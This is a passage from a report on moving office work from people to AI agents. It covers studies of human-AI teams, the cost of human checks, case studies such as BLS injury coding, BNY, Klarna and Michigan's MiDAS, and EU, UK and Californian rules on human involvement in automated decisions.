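The difference between 94% and 91% could easily be luck. But the assisted teams found fewer than half as many major errors as the unassisted teams, and that difference probably isn't luck. One possible reason is that the assisted teams relied on ChatGPT to notice problems. Brodeur and colleagues also mention that skilled researchers may have tried harder when they had no AI to share the responsibility.

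The organisers already knew of errors in the studies, so these worked much like planted errors. Teams missed 84.6% of them on average. The unassisted teams did best but still missed most. An office that plants errors may find that its checkers also miss most of them, especially if its agent's work is as complicated as research code.

The 37% is weaker evidence about human oversight than it seems, because people on the teams led by ChatGPT were not allowed to read the article or look at the data and code, so they had almost nothing to check its work against. The models, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, are also long out of date. In a 2026 test by Alizadeh and colleagues, Claude Code reproduced every selected result for 78.0% of papers without human help, while Codex did so for 35.8%. These figures can't be compared directly with the 94%, because the researchers chose different papers and kept only results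 they could reproduce themselves. Still, 37% is no longer a good estimate of what an AI can do alone. The newer test doesn't show whether agents have become good at finding errors in other people's work, which is a different task.

### Who is better at the task

An older review offers a partial explanation for the different results. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments published from 2020 to mid-2023. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. A person made the final decision in over 95% of the systems.

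The average combines two opposite results. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat people alone by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, adding a person made the result 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues give two examples from one research team, which used the same design and an AI with the same accuracy in both.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
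|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

Their explanation is that people who are good at a task can also tell when the AI is wrong. People who are barely better than guessing at spotting fake reviews are no better at spotting the AI's mistakes, so they overrule it when it is right.

This fits Merali's results well, since participants improved on models about as good as themselves and fell short of models that were much better. It fits the reproducibility study less well. Researchers in 2024 were far better at the job than ChatGPT, so on this pattern the assisted teams should have beaten the unassisted ones. At 94%, the reproduction rate had little room to improve, but teams had plenty of room to find more major errors, and the assisted teams found fewer than the unassisted ones.

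The kind of task probably matters too. A team reproducing a published figure knows it has succeeded when the numbers match. A consultant revising a report has no such test and may replace a good paragraph with a worse one without realising it. The invoice office is better placed than the consultant because it can usually tell who is right from the order and delivery note.

Vaccaro and colleagues' experiments mostly predate today's language models, but later medical trials show a similar pattern. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised trial from the same year in which doctors made better diagnoses with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave the first or the second opinion. The trial did not show that doctors with AI did better than the AI alone.

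This suggests that an ordinary clerk's check may add little in the invoice office, where the agent is slightly more accurate than the clerks. The check is more likely to help if the clerk has something the agent lacked, such as more time, a better view of the scan, or a way to phone the warehouse.

### What a check is worth

The office can put these rates into a formula. For each invoice, a check is worth

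L × (e × c − (1 − e) × s) − k

where L is the cost of an error, e is the agent's error rate, c is the catch rate, s is the spoil rate and k is the cost of the check. Suppose that an error costs $100, the clerks catch half of the agent's errors, and a check costs $1.50. With an error rate of 4%, catching errors saves $2.00 per invoice, so the check seems to earn $0.50. But if the clerks also spoil 1% of the correct results, that costs another $0.96, and the check loses $0.46 per invoice, or $4,600 a month.

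Each of the changes below would be enough to make the check break even, with everything else the same.

| | In the example | Needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate | 50% | 61.5% |
| Spoil rate | 1% | 0.52% |
| Cost of a check | $1.50 | $1.04 |
| Cost of an error | $100 | $144 |
| Agent's error rate | 4% | 4.9% |

The check reduces errors from 400 to 296, because the clerks catch 200 of the agent's errors and add 96. The office pays $15,000 a month to avoid 104 errors, or about $144 each. That might be reasonable if an error also does harm that the $100 doesn't cover, such as putting a small supplier out of business.

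Checking can make a better agent's results worse. If the agent's error rate were 1%, the clerks would catch 50 errors but spoil 99 correct results, so the total number of errors would rise from 100 to 149. With these catch and spoil rates, checking adds errors whenever the agent is wrong on less than about 2% of invoices. If the clerks caught only a quarter of the errors because errors had become rare, that threshold would rise to about 3.8%.

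The cheapest remedy may be to stop clerks from changing results on their own. In the example, they would object to 296 results a month and be right about 200 of them. If a senior clerk decided those cases at $10 each and always got them right, the office would spend $2,960 more, but no correct results would be spoiled. The $4,600 loss would become a gain of $2,040.

This also helps to explain why the agent may be a more useful checker than the clerks. When the agent checked the clerks, the total was 210 errors, under the assumptions used there. The office had two separate decisions on every invoice, and people focused on the 700 disagreements, more than half of which contained a clerk's error. When the clerks check the agent, they have to find 400 errors among 10,000 invoices with nothing to tell them where to look. However, when the agent is the checker, the clerks still do all the original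 work, so the office gets better decisions but saves no labour. Sending people only the agent's least confident cases, as under selective automation, recovers part of the advantage of having the agent check.

The cost of individual errors can matter more than any of these rates. In the earlier example, 10 of the agent's 400 errors were payments of forged invoices that cost $4,000 each. If the clerks catch half of the cheap errors and half of the expensive ones, the full check gains $14,900 a month. If they catch half of the cheap errors but none of the expensive ones, it loses $5,100. Checking only the sender and the bank account might cost $0.30 per invoice. If this shorter check stopped eight of the ten forgeries and introduced no new errors, it would prevent $32,000 in losses a month at a cost of $3,000, while leaving 392 of the 400 errors in place.

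## What happened in organisations that made the move?

Few organisations have published enough about a handover to show whether the machine did the work as well as people. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics is the best exception. Since 2014 it has moved the coding of workplace injuries from people to software, and its staff have published accuracy tests, yearly coverage figures and the reasons some work went back to people. Most other accounts come from companies that use or sell agents, and they report speed far more often than accuracy.

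### Coding injury reports at the Bureau of Labor Statistics

Every year the bureau asks a sample of American employers to describe workplace injuries and illnesses, then converts each description into codes it can count. *OSS in the Federal Statistical System* (Oh, 2024) gives the example of a sanitation worker who slipped on a wet floor while mopping a gym and broke an arm. The codes record the worker's occupation (janitor), the nature of the injury (fracture), the part of the body (arm), the event (a fall) and the source (the floor). Some cases also need a code for a secondary source.

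The software that now assigns most of these codes picks from fixed lists and can't look anything up or write to an employer, so it isn't an agent. But the bureau went through some of the same stages as an office with an agent, and it has more than a decade of experience.

The work was slow and hard to reduce to rules. *Automated Coding of Worker Injury Narratives* (Measure, 2014) estimated that the first round of coding took 25,000 hours a year for about 300,000 cases, or five minutes a case. In the 2011 survey, more than 80% of the janitors and cleaners had job titles that contained neither "janitor" nor "cleaner", so a rule that looked for those words would have missed them.

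People also disagreed about the right codes. *Deep neural networks for worker injury autocoding* (Measure, 2017) reports that when the bureau asked selected experts to code the same 1,000 cases, pairs of experts agreed on an average of only 70.4% of codes. Some cases had no clear answer. A "firefighter/paramedic", for example, fits two separate occupations in the classification. If the bureau had required a program to match one expert on 80% of codes, most of its other experts would have failed too.

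### Two comparisons with human coders

Measure, an economist at the bureau who worked on the software, first compared it with people in 2014, using the codes people had originally assigned as the reference. He took 1,000 cases from 2011, hid their codes and gave each case to three trained coders. For occupation, the coders matched the original code 64.4% of the time and the best program 78.0%. For the event that caused the injury, the coders matched it 47.6% of the time and the best program about 49%.

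These are agreement rates, and they favoured the program because it had learned the bureau's habits, including its mistakes, from 260,000 other cases in the same year's records.

In the later comparison, three experts from different regions coded each of 1,000 cases without seeing the original codes or discussing them. Experts in the national office then adjudicated the disagreements, and Measure scored both people and programs against the resulting codes. The human figures below cover the bureau's whole process in 2011, including automatic checks and two levels of review, so they correspond to the combined work of the clerks and supervisor in the invoice office.

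| Type of code | Human process | Older program | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation | 68.3% | 75.0% | 78.6% |
| Nature of injury | 80.4% | 88.3% | 91.1% |
| Part of body | 84.4% | 88.4% | 91.9% |
| Event | 52.4% | 61.3% | 69.8% |
| Source | 62.8% | 66.7% | 75.8% |
| Secondary source | 79.4% | Not available | 85.0% |

Averaged over the six types of code, the neural network made 39% fewer errors than people. It also beat them on a score that weights rare and common codes equally, so its lead didn't come only from the easy, frequent cases.

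The older program, which the bureau was using at the time, shows why an office should look at how serious the errors are. It chose the exact event code more often than people did, but about 48% of its errors fell in the wrong broad category, such as any kind of fall, compared with 38% of people's. When Measure counted only the broad category, people were right 82.1% of the time and the older program 81.4%. The pattern was the same for the source of the injury. These gaps are small enough to be due to chance, and the neural network beat people on both measures, but an exact-match score alone would not have shown them.

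This is good evidence, but it isn't independent, because Measure was testing software he had worked on. Using the experts' codes as the reference may also be slightly unfair to the human coders. *Note to Reviewer* (Kaplan, 2021) explains that coders often have to call employers back for missing information, so an original code might rest on a phone call the experts didn't know about. That could explain some of the apparent human errors, but probably not a gap of more than ten percentage points on four of the six types of code.

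### From checking people to replacing them

According to Oh, the bureau first used the software only for review. The software apparently checked people's codes before it assigned any of its own. The published schemes for agents leave out this stage.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics dates the start of selective automation to the 2014 survey. *Autocoding the Survey of Occupational Injuries and Illnesses* describes how to choose the threshold for using the program's code instead of a human's. For each possible threshold, the bureau combined the program's codes above it with the human codes below it and compared the mixture with the expert reference, looking for the threshold that gave the best overall quality.

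This method guards against the invoice office's mistake, described earlier, of giving its agent easy cases that the clerks would have decided better. If people outperform the program on the cases just above a threshold, using that threshold makes the mixture worse, and the bureau would choose a higher one.

The share of codes that the program assigned grew quickly but unevenly. The figures below come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Percent of SOII codes automatically assigned by survey year*, and the averages are calculated from them.

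| Survey year | Occupation | Nature | Part | Event | Source | Secondary source | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 26% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| 2015 | 60% | 42% | 57% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 27% |
| 2016 | 75% | 70% | 68% | 14% | 25% | 0% | 42% |
| 2017 | 77% | 70% | 68% | 46% | 46% | 0% | 51% |
| 2018 | 86% | 94% | 93% | 59% | 74% | 0% | 68% |
| 2019 | 90% | 94% | 91% | 73% | 71% | 91% | 85% |
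| 2020 | 65% | 73% | 70% | 66% | 50% | 73% | 66% |
| 2021 | 81% | 95% | 91% | 95% | 94% | 93% | 92% |
| 2022 | 83% | 95% | 95% | 93% | 92% | 94% | 92% |
| 2023 | 89% | 72% | 82% | 81% | 84% | 79% | 81% |

The bureau began with occupation codes, where the program had its largest lead over people in the 2014 test. It added event and source codes two years later. Coverage for nature and part codes rose sharply in 2018, when the bureau replaced the older program with a neural network.

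Coverage fell in 2020 because of COVID-19. The program's training data contained no cases of the disease, so the bureau sent every case that mentioned "covid" or "corona" to people. It then trained the program on the cases they coded, and by 2021 coverage was higher than before the pandemic.

The fall in 2023 probably has a different cause, because that year the bureau adopted a new version of its injury classification and the old training data no longer matched the codes. Coverage of all five injury codes fell, while coverage of occupation codes, which belong to a separate classification, rose from 83% to 89%. Measure had warned in 2017 that a new classification might force a return to manual coding until people had coded enough new examples.

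In both years the bureau gave the program a smaller share of cases instead of letting it code unfamiliar ones. An invoice office could prepare for a similar situation by keeping enough clerks to take back a fifth of its cases for a year. It would have to decide this before cutting staff, because the bureau could code the COVID-19 cases by hand only with people who still knew how.

### What the bureau's people still do

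The coverage figures understate the remaining human work because they count codes, and a person has to read the whole description even if only one of its codes is missing. In 2022, people assigned between 5% and 17% of each type of code. They would have worked on 17% of cases if the missing codes always fell on the same cases, and 48% if they never did. An office whose agent fills in several fields per invoice should therefore measure how many invoices need no person.

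Staff have also moved to other work. Nextgov's *How the Bureau of Labor Statistics is Ditching Hand-coding Data* (2019) quotes Measure as saying that automation freed people to spend more time on "other important things". The bureau hasn't published how many of the original 25,000 hours it saved.

Another task is to keep checking the program. Measure's presentation recommends holding back a sample of cases and reassessing the program continually. This matters more as the program assigns a larger share of the codes. When it assigns 92% of them, most new records are its own output, so a new version trained on those records could repeat its mistakes. A sample that people code independently avoids this problem.

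The bureau also considered showing the program's suggestions to its coders. Kaplan planned an experiment in which some participants would see suggested codes before making their own choice, others would see them only afterwards, and a control group would see none. Some participants would be told that the program was highly accurate, and others that it might make mistakes. The participants would be online workers, partly because the bureau had too few coders for a study and partly because a bad early experience might put real coders off later versions. A small office runs the same risk if it tests a poor agent on the few clerks who will later work with it.

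The program assigned between 72% and 89% of each type of code in the 2023 survey, according to the latest official figures. Since 2021 it has used a newer kind of neural network, built on an existing open-source language model. The 39% reduction in errors applies to the earlier design, so it doesn't show how accurate the present one is. The bureau also has advantages that many offices lack. It had 1.3 million coded examples by 2017, and one wrong code only slightly distorts a statistic, whereas a mistake in other office work can leave a supplier unpaid.

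### BNY's digital employees

The American bank BNY uses AI agents and treats them unusually like employees. One of its "digital employees" can be a bundle of agents with its own login and email address, according to Axios' *This Wall Street bank has over 100 "digital employees"* (2025). The bank reported having roughly 140 of them in April 2026, according to PYMNTS's *BNY’s AI Strategy Signals a New Era of Platform Banking* (2026).

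The most detailed account is Microsoft's *The making of a frontier firm*, which describes a narrow first task in payments. Staff were correcting thousands of payments a day with problems such as missing country codes and badly written addresses. Scripted software had helped little because the scripts took so much effort to maintain. The agent reads the address on an international payment, uses a mapping service to identify the country, and submits the corrected payment to a person for review. Another agent drafts replies to clients who ask about payments, also for a person to review.

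BNY applies the same arrangement to software. HR Grapevine (2025) describes an agent that finds a flaw in the bank's code, writes a correction and sends it to a manager for approval. The bank also confines each digital employee to one team so that none has broad access to company information. People check the agent in all three examples, so BNY's count of 140 digital employees is not a count of agents working unattended.

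Before an agent goes into use, its proposal passes through sixteen steps, including review boards, compliance checks and a model risk assessment. The published description doesn't specify how accurate an agent must be to pass or whether it has to work in shadow mode first. A committee can approve a well-documented agent that does the work worse than the staff.

BNY's published results are mostly about time. According to Microsoft, a payment check that used to take five or six minutes now takes less than 30 seconds, and open payment investigations have fallen by nearly 80%. PYMNTS reports that AI has made client onboarding more than 20% faster. These are BNY's own figures, and Microsoft supplies the bank with cloud computing and AI assistants.

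None of them shows whether the corrections are right. An agent that entered the wrong country could also clear a backlog quickly, though the backlog would grow again once the payments came back. It's also unclear whether the 30 seconds include the human review. If a reviewer needs another two minutes, the saving is about three minutes per payment instead of five.

Forrester's *BNY Built Its Digital Workforce Backward* is more enthusiastic. The analyst firm worked with the bank for months, and its report attributes BNY's success to building a common platform and training staff before deploying agents. It also notes that BNY logs every action with the agent's reason for it. But the report also relies on the bank's figures, and a logged reason doesn't prove that the agent did the work properly.

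Besides speed, BNY monitors missed transactions and how often reviewers approve the agent's work, and its managers can see both on a dashboard. At one point, reviewers were sending back some of the payment agent's responses. Microsoft attributes this to habits from the old way of working rather than to mistakes by the agent.

Reviewers may indeed have rejected responses out of habit. T-Tech also found that many rejections reflected personal preference. But the team responsible for the agent is poorly placed to judge this alone, because it could conveniently blame any rejection on the reviewers' habits. BNY could test this explanation by having experienced payment staff judge a sample of the rejected responses.

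None of these accounts gives an error rate for the agents or for the people who did the work before, and none reports the result of a parallel run. BNY may have measured both internally. According to public accounts, its agents save time when people review their work, but nobody outside the bank can tell whether the agents do the work as well as its staff.

### Goldman Sachs and trade accounting

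Goldman Sachs has published even less. In February 2026 its chief information officer, Marco Argenti, said the bank had spent six months developing agents with engineers from Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. OODA Loop's *Goldman Sachs is tapping Anthropic’s AI model to automate accounting, compliance roles* reports that the agents would do the accounting for trades and transactions, and vet and onboard new clients. Argenti said the work was in its early stages and that he expected to launch the agents "soon", but he gave no date.

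*Goldman Sachs AI deploys Anthropic systems with success* (AI News) reports that project leaders at Goldman Sachs prepared by observing existing workflows with people who knew the work well. The bank combines Claude with rule-based systems and human oversight to handle work with many exceptions, according to *Goldman equips AI agents to do trade accounting, onboarding* (American Banker).

This division makes sense for accounting because fixed rules can match most trades cheaply and predictably, leaving the agent with mismatches that need interpretation. But the division also makes the error rate over all trades a poor measure of the agent's accuracy. If rules handle 95% of trades correctly and the agent gets 20% of the remainder wrong, the combined error rate is only 1%.

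There appears to be no published accuracy test or parallel-run result for either task, although AI News' headline uses the word "success". Observer's *Goldman Sachs’ Information Chief Marco Argenti Deepens A.I. Push with Anthropic* (2026) says the aim is to speed up data-heavy tasks without adding staff. There also appears to be no public confirmation of how much accounting or onboarding work the agents now do.

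PYMNTS's *Goldman Benches Its Vibe Coders While BNY Lets Everyone Build* (2026) reported in November that Goldman had restricted AI coding tools largely to engineers and quantitative specialists. This more recent news concerns a different kind of work, and it doesn't show that the accounting agents failed or that the bank withdrew them.

Trade accounting would suit a published parallel run well. Even a one-page summary with both error rates would be more useful than another announcement.

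### The AI laboratories' own work

The companies that build the strongest models also hand work to them. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August. People still supervise that work, so the figure does not show how much Claude does without them. A project that Claude leads may need a researcher to choose the goal, correct its course or reject the result.

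Anthropic also used its own models to rate Claude's work, and they may share blind spots with the Claude model they rated. The 26% is therefore the company's own estimate of how work is divided, and it doesn't measure how well Claude does that work.

OpenAI's figure is more useful for planning. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that over half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed human intervention. At that rate, an agent that succeeds on 80 of 100 such tasks would finish fewer than 40 of them alone.

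An intervention could be a one-line hint or an hour of repairs, so the figure doesn't measure how much work people did. It is still a reason for an office to record help separately from success. An invoice agent that completes 95% of cases when a clerk can answer its questions might complete far fewer overnight, when no clerk is there.

### Michigan's false fraud findings

Michigan's unemployment agency removed people from some fraud decisions before establishing that its system worked. In October 2013 it introduced MiDAS, a program that looked for fraud in unemployment claims. MiDAS followed fixed rules and wasn't an AI agent, but until August 2015 it could find a claimant guilty of fraud without an employee examining the case.

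The program flagged differences between what claimants and employers had reported, then sent the claimant a questionnaire. If no reply arrived in time, it could treat that as evidence of fraud. Many questionnaires went to online accounts that people no longer checked because their benefits had ended. People accused of fraud could have to repay the benefits plus a penalty of four times that amount, and the state collected the money from their wages and tax refunds.

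The agency later reviewed 22,427 fraud findings made by the computer alone and concluded that 93% were wrong. A wider review found errors in 85% of 40,195 computer-only findings and 44% of 22,589 findings in which an employee had taken some part. The state conducted both reviews and had little reason to exaggerate the error rates. In 2022 it agreed to pay $20 million to settle a lawsuit by people it had falsely accused.

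The 44% is also worrying, because involving employees clearly didn't make the findings reliable. The gap between 85% and 44% doesn't measure how many errors employees caught, since they may have handled different cases from the computer.

The agency could have discovered the problem almost immediately, without thousands of cases or a carefully chosen margin, by having an experienced investigator re-examine 20 of the findings. If 93% of the findings were wrong, the investigator would have expected to overturn about 19 of them.

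Shadow mode would have helped too, because investigators would have reached different conclusions on many flagged claims. But in shadow mode the program wouldn't have sent its questionnaires, so nobody would have learned how many people failed to answer them. A period in which investigators had to approve each finding, and tried to contact people who hadn't replied, would have tested both the rules and the notices.

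### Commonwealth Bank's 45 jobs

In July 2025 Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing an AI voice bot to answer calls. The Finance Sector Union, which represents the bank's staff, challenged the decision, saying that calls were increasing and that the bank was offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer the phones. In August the bank reversed the cuts, apologised, and acknowledged that it had assessed the jobs wrongly.

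According to the union, the bank had claimed the bot cut calls by 2,000 a week. Even if that was right, it's a small number for 45 jobs. At ten minutes a call, 2,000 calls take about 333 hours, roughly the working week of nine people. To fill the time of 45 people, each call would have to last about 50 minutes, or about 25 minutes if staff spent only half of their paid hours on calls.

This calculation assumes that the 45 people mainly answered calls, and the bank may have had other reasons to expect savings. But it shows that the bank should have tracked how many calls still reached people and how long those calls took, for long enough to include busy weeks, before deciding how many people it could do without.

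The bank didn't publish an error rate for the bot, and the dispute was about workload, so the public record doesn't show whether shadow mode would have revealed a fault in the bot. Even a bot that correctly answers every call it takes can leave the bank short of staff if total calls rise or customers ring again to speak to a person.

### Klarna's partial return to human service

In February 2024 Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced that its AI assistant, built with OpenAI, had handled 2.3 million customer service conversations in its first month. That was two-thirds of its customer service chats, which Klarna equated to the work of 700 full-time agents. It also reported customer satisfaction equal to that of human staff and 25% fewer repeat enquiries. All these figures came from the company.

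In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had given too much weight to cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna began recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a person. The AI assistant stayed in use, although some reports presented the change as Klarna abandoning AI. In November 2025 the company said the assistant was doing the work of 853 full-time agents, more than at launch.

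The original satisfaction figure could have been accurate even if customers had become less satisfied overall. Suppose two-thirds of chats are simple and one-third are difficult, and human staff satisfy 90% of customers with simple problems and 60% of those with difficult ones, for an average of 80%. If the assistant takes all the simple chats and satisfies 80% of those customers, its score equals the old human average. But satisfaction has fallen from 90% to 80% on simple chats and from 80% to about 73% across all chats.

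Klarna has not published enough to show whether the assistant gave worse answers, whether it kept difficult cases too long, or whether customers simply wanted a person. Those problems call for different remedies. Klarna's experience is a warning about using cost as the main measure, but it doesn't show at which stage the handover went wrong. Klarna could have avoided this uncertainty by randomly assigning similar chats to people and to the assistant, then comparing the results. T-Tech did something like this in its live tests.

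## Where does the law keep a person in the process?

Klarna brought people back into customer service for business reasons. For some other work, the law determines whether a person must take part, and an agent's accuracy makes little difference. A lender in the EU can't avoid the rules on automated loan refusals by showing that its agent makes fewer mistakes than its loan officers. Whether those rules apply depends on how the decision affects the applicant and how much a person was involved in making it.

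The law sometimes bans an agent from making a decision, but more often it lets the agent decide and gives the affected person the right to have a human reconsider. An office therefore needs to know whether a person must take part before a decision takes effect or only be available afterwards.

### Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, has applied since May 2018. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has a legal or similarly significant effect on them. One example in the regulation's preamble is the automatic refusal of an online credit application.

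The rule has three exceptions. An automated decision is allowed if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. A company relying on the contract or on consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. The exceptions are narrower for sensitive data, such as health records.

It is often unclear whether an automated decision is "necessary", because a loan officer could usually have assessed the application. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed that a decision could count as necessary even if a person could have made it. The proposal is separate from the AI amendments that became law in July 2026, and a lender shouldn't rely on it unless it has been adopted.

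Companies may also argue that their software only advises. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice limited this argument in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving SCHUFA's score, an estimate of how likely the applicant was to repay. SCHUFA wouldn't fully explain the score to the applicant and maintained that the bank had made the decision. The court held that producing the score is an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to lend. It reasoned that the applicant would otherwise be unprotected, because the bank couldn't explain the score and the agency wouldn't have to.

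Suppose an agent scores 1,000 loan applications, and a loan officer refuses all 200 that fall below a cut-off. The officer signs every refusal, but the score determined them all. The ruling concerned two separate companies, so it is less certain how it applies to an agent and an officer at the same bank. Even so, a bank that keeps the officer only to sign takes a considerable legal risk.

### How the UK reversed the rule

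The UK kept a version of Article 22 after leaving the EU. On 5 February 2026 the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* finished replacing it with Articles 22A to 22D, which let companies rely on software alone for most decisions that significantly affect people. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance* (2026) quotes the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data-protection regulator, describing a move from "a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards".

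The company must tell people about such decisions and enable them to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The use of sensitive data is still restricted, and requires either explicit consent to everything the decision is based on or a contractual or legal basis combined with a substantial public interest.

A British lender can therefore let an agent refuse ordinary loan applications without anyone reviewing the decisions first, but it still needs trained staff to reconsider refusals when applicants object. If the agent refuses 2,000 applicants a month and 5% object, staff have to reconsider 100 refusals.

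### What makes human involvement meaningful

Under the UK Act, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The Act doesn't list what a reviewer must do, but draft guidance in the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) says the reviewer should consider the relevant data, understand the system's limitations, and have the authority to change the result before it takes effect. Designing the system or entering the data doesn't count as meaningful involvement.

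The reviewer has to do this for every decision, so the spot checks an office might use under selective automation aren't enough. If an agent decides 1,000 loan applications and a person reviews 50 at random, the other 950 are still solely automated. In the ICO's contrasting example, a manager reviews clocking-in data before deciding whether to warn an employee about lateness. That decision has meaningful human involvement, even though software flagged the employee.

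The guidance may change. *AI and recruitment*, an article by the law firm Edwin Coe, said the ICO expected to finish the guidance later in 2026 and would then develop a statutory code of practice.

A reviewer who approves everything may still be meaningfully involved, but the approvals alone don't show that anyone considered the cases. Data Protection Report, commenting on an earlier ICO proposal, warned that decisions may count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agree with the system and can't show that they genuinely assessed its output.

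The Amsterdam Court of Appeal reached a similar conclusion in 2023. Uber had deactivated drivers' accounts over suspected fraud and argued that its staff had reviewed the cases. The court found the staff's involvement little more than symbolic.

An office can often spot this problem from the workload. A loan officer who approves 400 of the agent's refusals in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each, which is hardly enough to read an application. The office should record which documents the officer opened and why the officer agreed. Planted errors, described earlier, would help show that officers reject bad proposals, although the ICO's draft doesn't ask for them.

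The UK Act sets a weaker test for the intelligence services, whose process only has to give a person an opportunity to accept, reject or influence the decision. An ordinary company can't rely on such an opportunity if nobody uses it.

Many employers may already be breaking this rule without realising it. Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* reports that the ICO spoke to 30 employers about automated recruitment and concluded that many were probably making solely automated decisions with significant effects on applicants.

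### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act adds duties for AI systems it classes as high-risk, including those used to hire or dismiss staff and to judge whether individuals are creditworthy. Under Article 14, the maker must design such a system so that people can oversee it effectively, which includes being able to understand its limits, notice faults, override its output and stop it. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

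Article 14 of the EU AI Act doesn't generally require a person to approve each result. A bank could satisfy it with a well-supervised agent that decides most loan applications alone, and still break Article 22 of the GDPR.

These duties don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those used in employment and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The GDPR already applies.

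The rules apply to systems already in use before those dates only if their design later changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. An agent whose supplier replaces the underlying model every few months could lose this exemption, because a new model might count as a significant change.

Under the Act, a system that only looks for departures from earlier patterns of human decisions can fall outside the high-risk category, provided it doesn't replace or influence those decisions without proper human review. This exemption doesn't apply to systems that profile individuals, which an agent would almost certainly do in the stage where it checks people's loan decisions.

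### California's ban on AI-only dismissals

California went further on dismissals in September 2026, when its governor signed the "No Robo Bosses Act", which prohibits employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. The act takes effect on 1 July 2027, according to National Law Review's *California Governor Signs 3 Bills Targeting AI and Workplace Surveillance* (2026).

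If an employer relies "primarily" on such a system, a person must corroborate the output with the underlying information or other evidence, such as personnel records or witness interviews. National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* (2026) explains that the employer can't use an output that this person can't corroborate, or finds inaccurate, incomplete or misleading. The employer must also tell the employee in writing that it relied primarily on the system and that a person corroborated the output.

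National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills* gives the example of software that reads timecards and flags an employee as chronically absent. If the employee's file shows protected leave, the employer can't dismiss the employee on the basis of that output. A reviewer who looked only at the timecards would agree with the software and miss the reason for the absences. (This article gives the starting date as 1 January 2027, perhaps because another workplace law signed at the same time begins then.)

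California's privacy regulator has rules for businesses that use automated technology to make significant decisions about people, including decisions about jobs and loans. From 1 January 2027, these businesses must notify people beforehand and, with some exceptions, let them opt out. The rules don't apply if a person knows how to interpret the technology's output, considers it alongside other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. A federal law covers much of the data held by banks, which exempts it from the state's privacy law, so these rules will probably matter more for employment than for loans.

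### Guidance for banks and for agents

American guidance on bank models concerns the quality of the model, whether or not a person makes the final decision. In a joint decision with two other regulators on 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve replaced the 2011 text, SR 11-7, with its *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026).

The new text recommends validating a model, normally before its first use, and monitoring it afterwards. Experts who are independent enough to be objective should challenge the model, and they need enough standing in the bank to get it changed. Validation can include comparing the model with other models (benchmarking) and comparing its output with what happened, such as how many borrowers failed to repay (outcomes analysis). The same principles apply to models bought from a supplier.

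An invoice office could copy this by having someone outside the project compare its agent's decisions with another agent's and with adjudicated decisions. Outcomes analysis is harder for loan refusals because of the selective labels problem described earlier.

This guidance has no legal force, and a bank won't face supervisory criticism merely for departing from it, but regulators can still act if poor control of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. The guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". If an agent reads a loan file and consults a conventional credit-scoring model, the guidance covers the scoring model but not the agent. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), another regulator's notice, says that the agencies planned to ask for information about banks' use of AI, including agents.

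In January 2026, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a voluntary framework specifically for AI agents. It recommends limiting what an agent can access and do, and making particular people accountable for it. It also advises organisations to decide which actions need human approval, especially those that are hard to undo, such as payments. Organisations are also advised to check that this oversight stays effective, since people may come to trust the agent too much. The invoice office might therefore require approval whenever a supplier's bank details change, but not for every routine payment.

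### Consulting staff

Some employers must involve staff representatives long before an agent decides anything. In Germany, the works council, which represents employees, has a say in introducing technology that can monitor their behaviour or performance. Recording clerks' screens and clicks to train an agent would normally fall under this rule. A court in Nanterre, France, suspended a company's AI tools in February 2025 because the company had started a pilot with staff before finishing the required consultation.

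Once the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems apply, employers will have to inform workers and their representatives before using such systems in the workplace. If a handover leads to large-scale job cuts, employers in the EU and the UK must also consult workers' representatives about the cuts. California requires only notice of mass layoffs. From 1 January 2027, if automation is a substantial cause of the layoffs, the notice must identify the technology and the job functions it is taking over.

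### Invoices, loans and dismissals

| | Invoice from a company | Refusal of a personal loan | Dismissal |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Agent may decide alone | Agent may decide alone only under an Article 22 exception | A person should decide |
| UK | Agent may decide alone | Agent may decide alone, with safeguards and limits on sensitive data | A person should decide, because of employment law |
| California | Agent may decide alone | No general requirement for a person to decide | A person must corroborate the agent's output from July 2027 |

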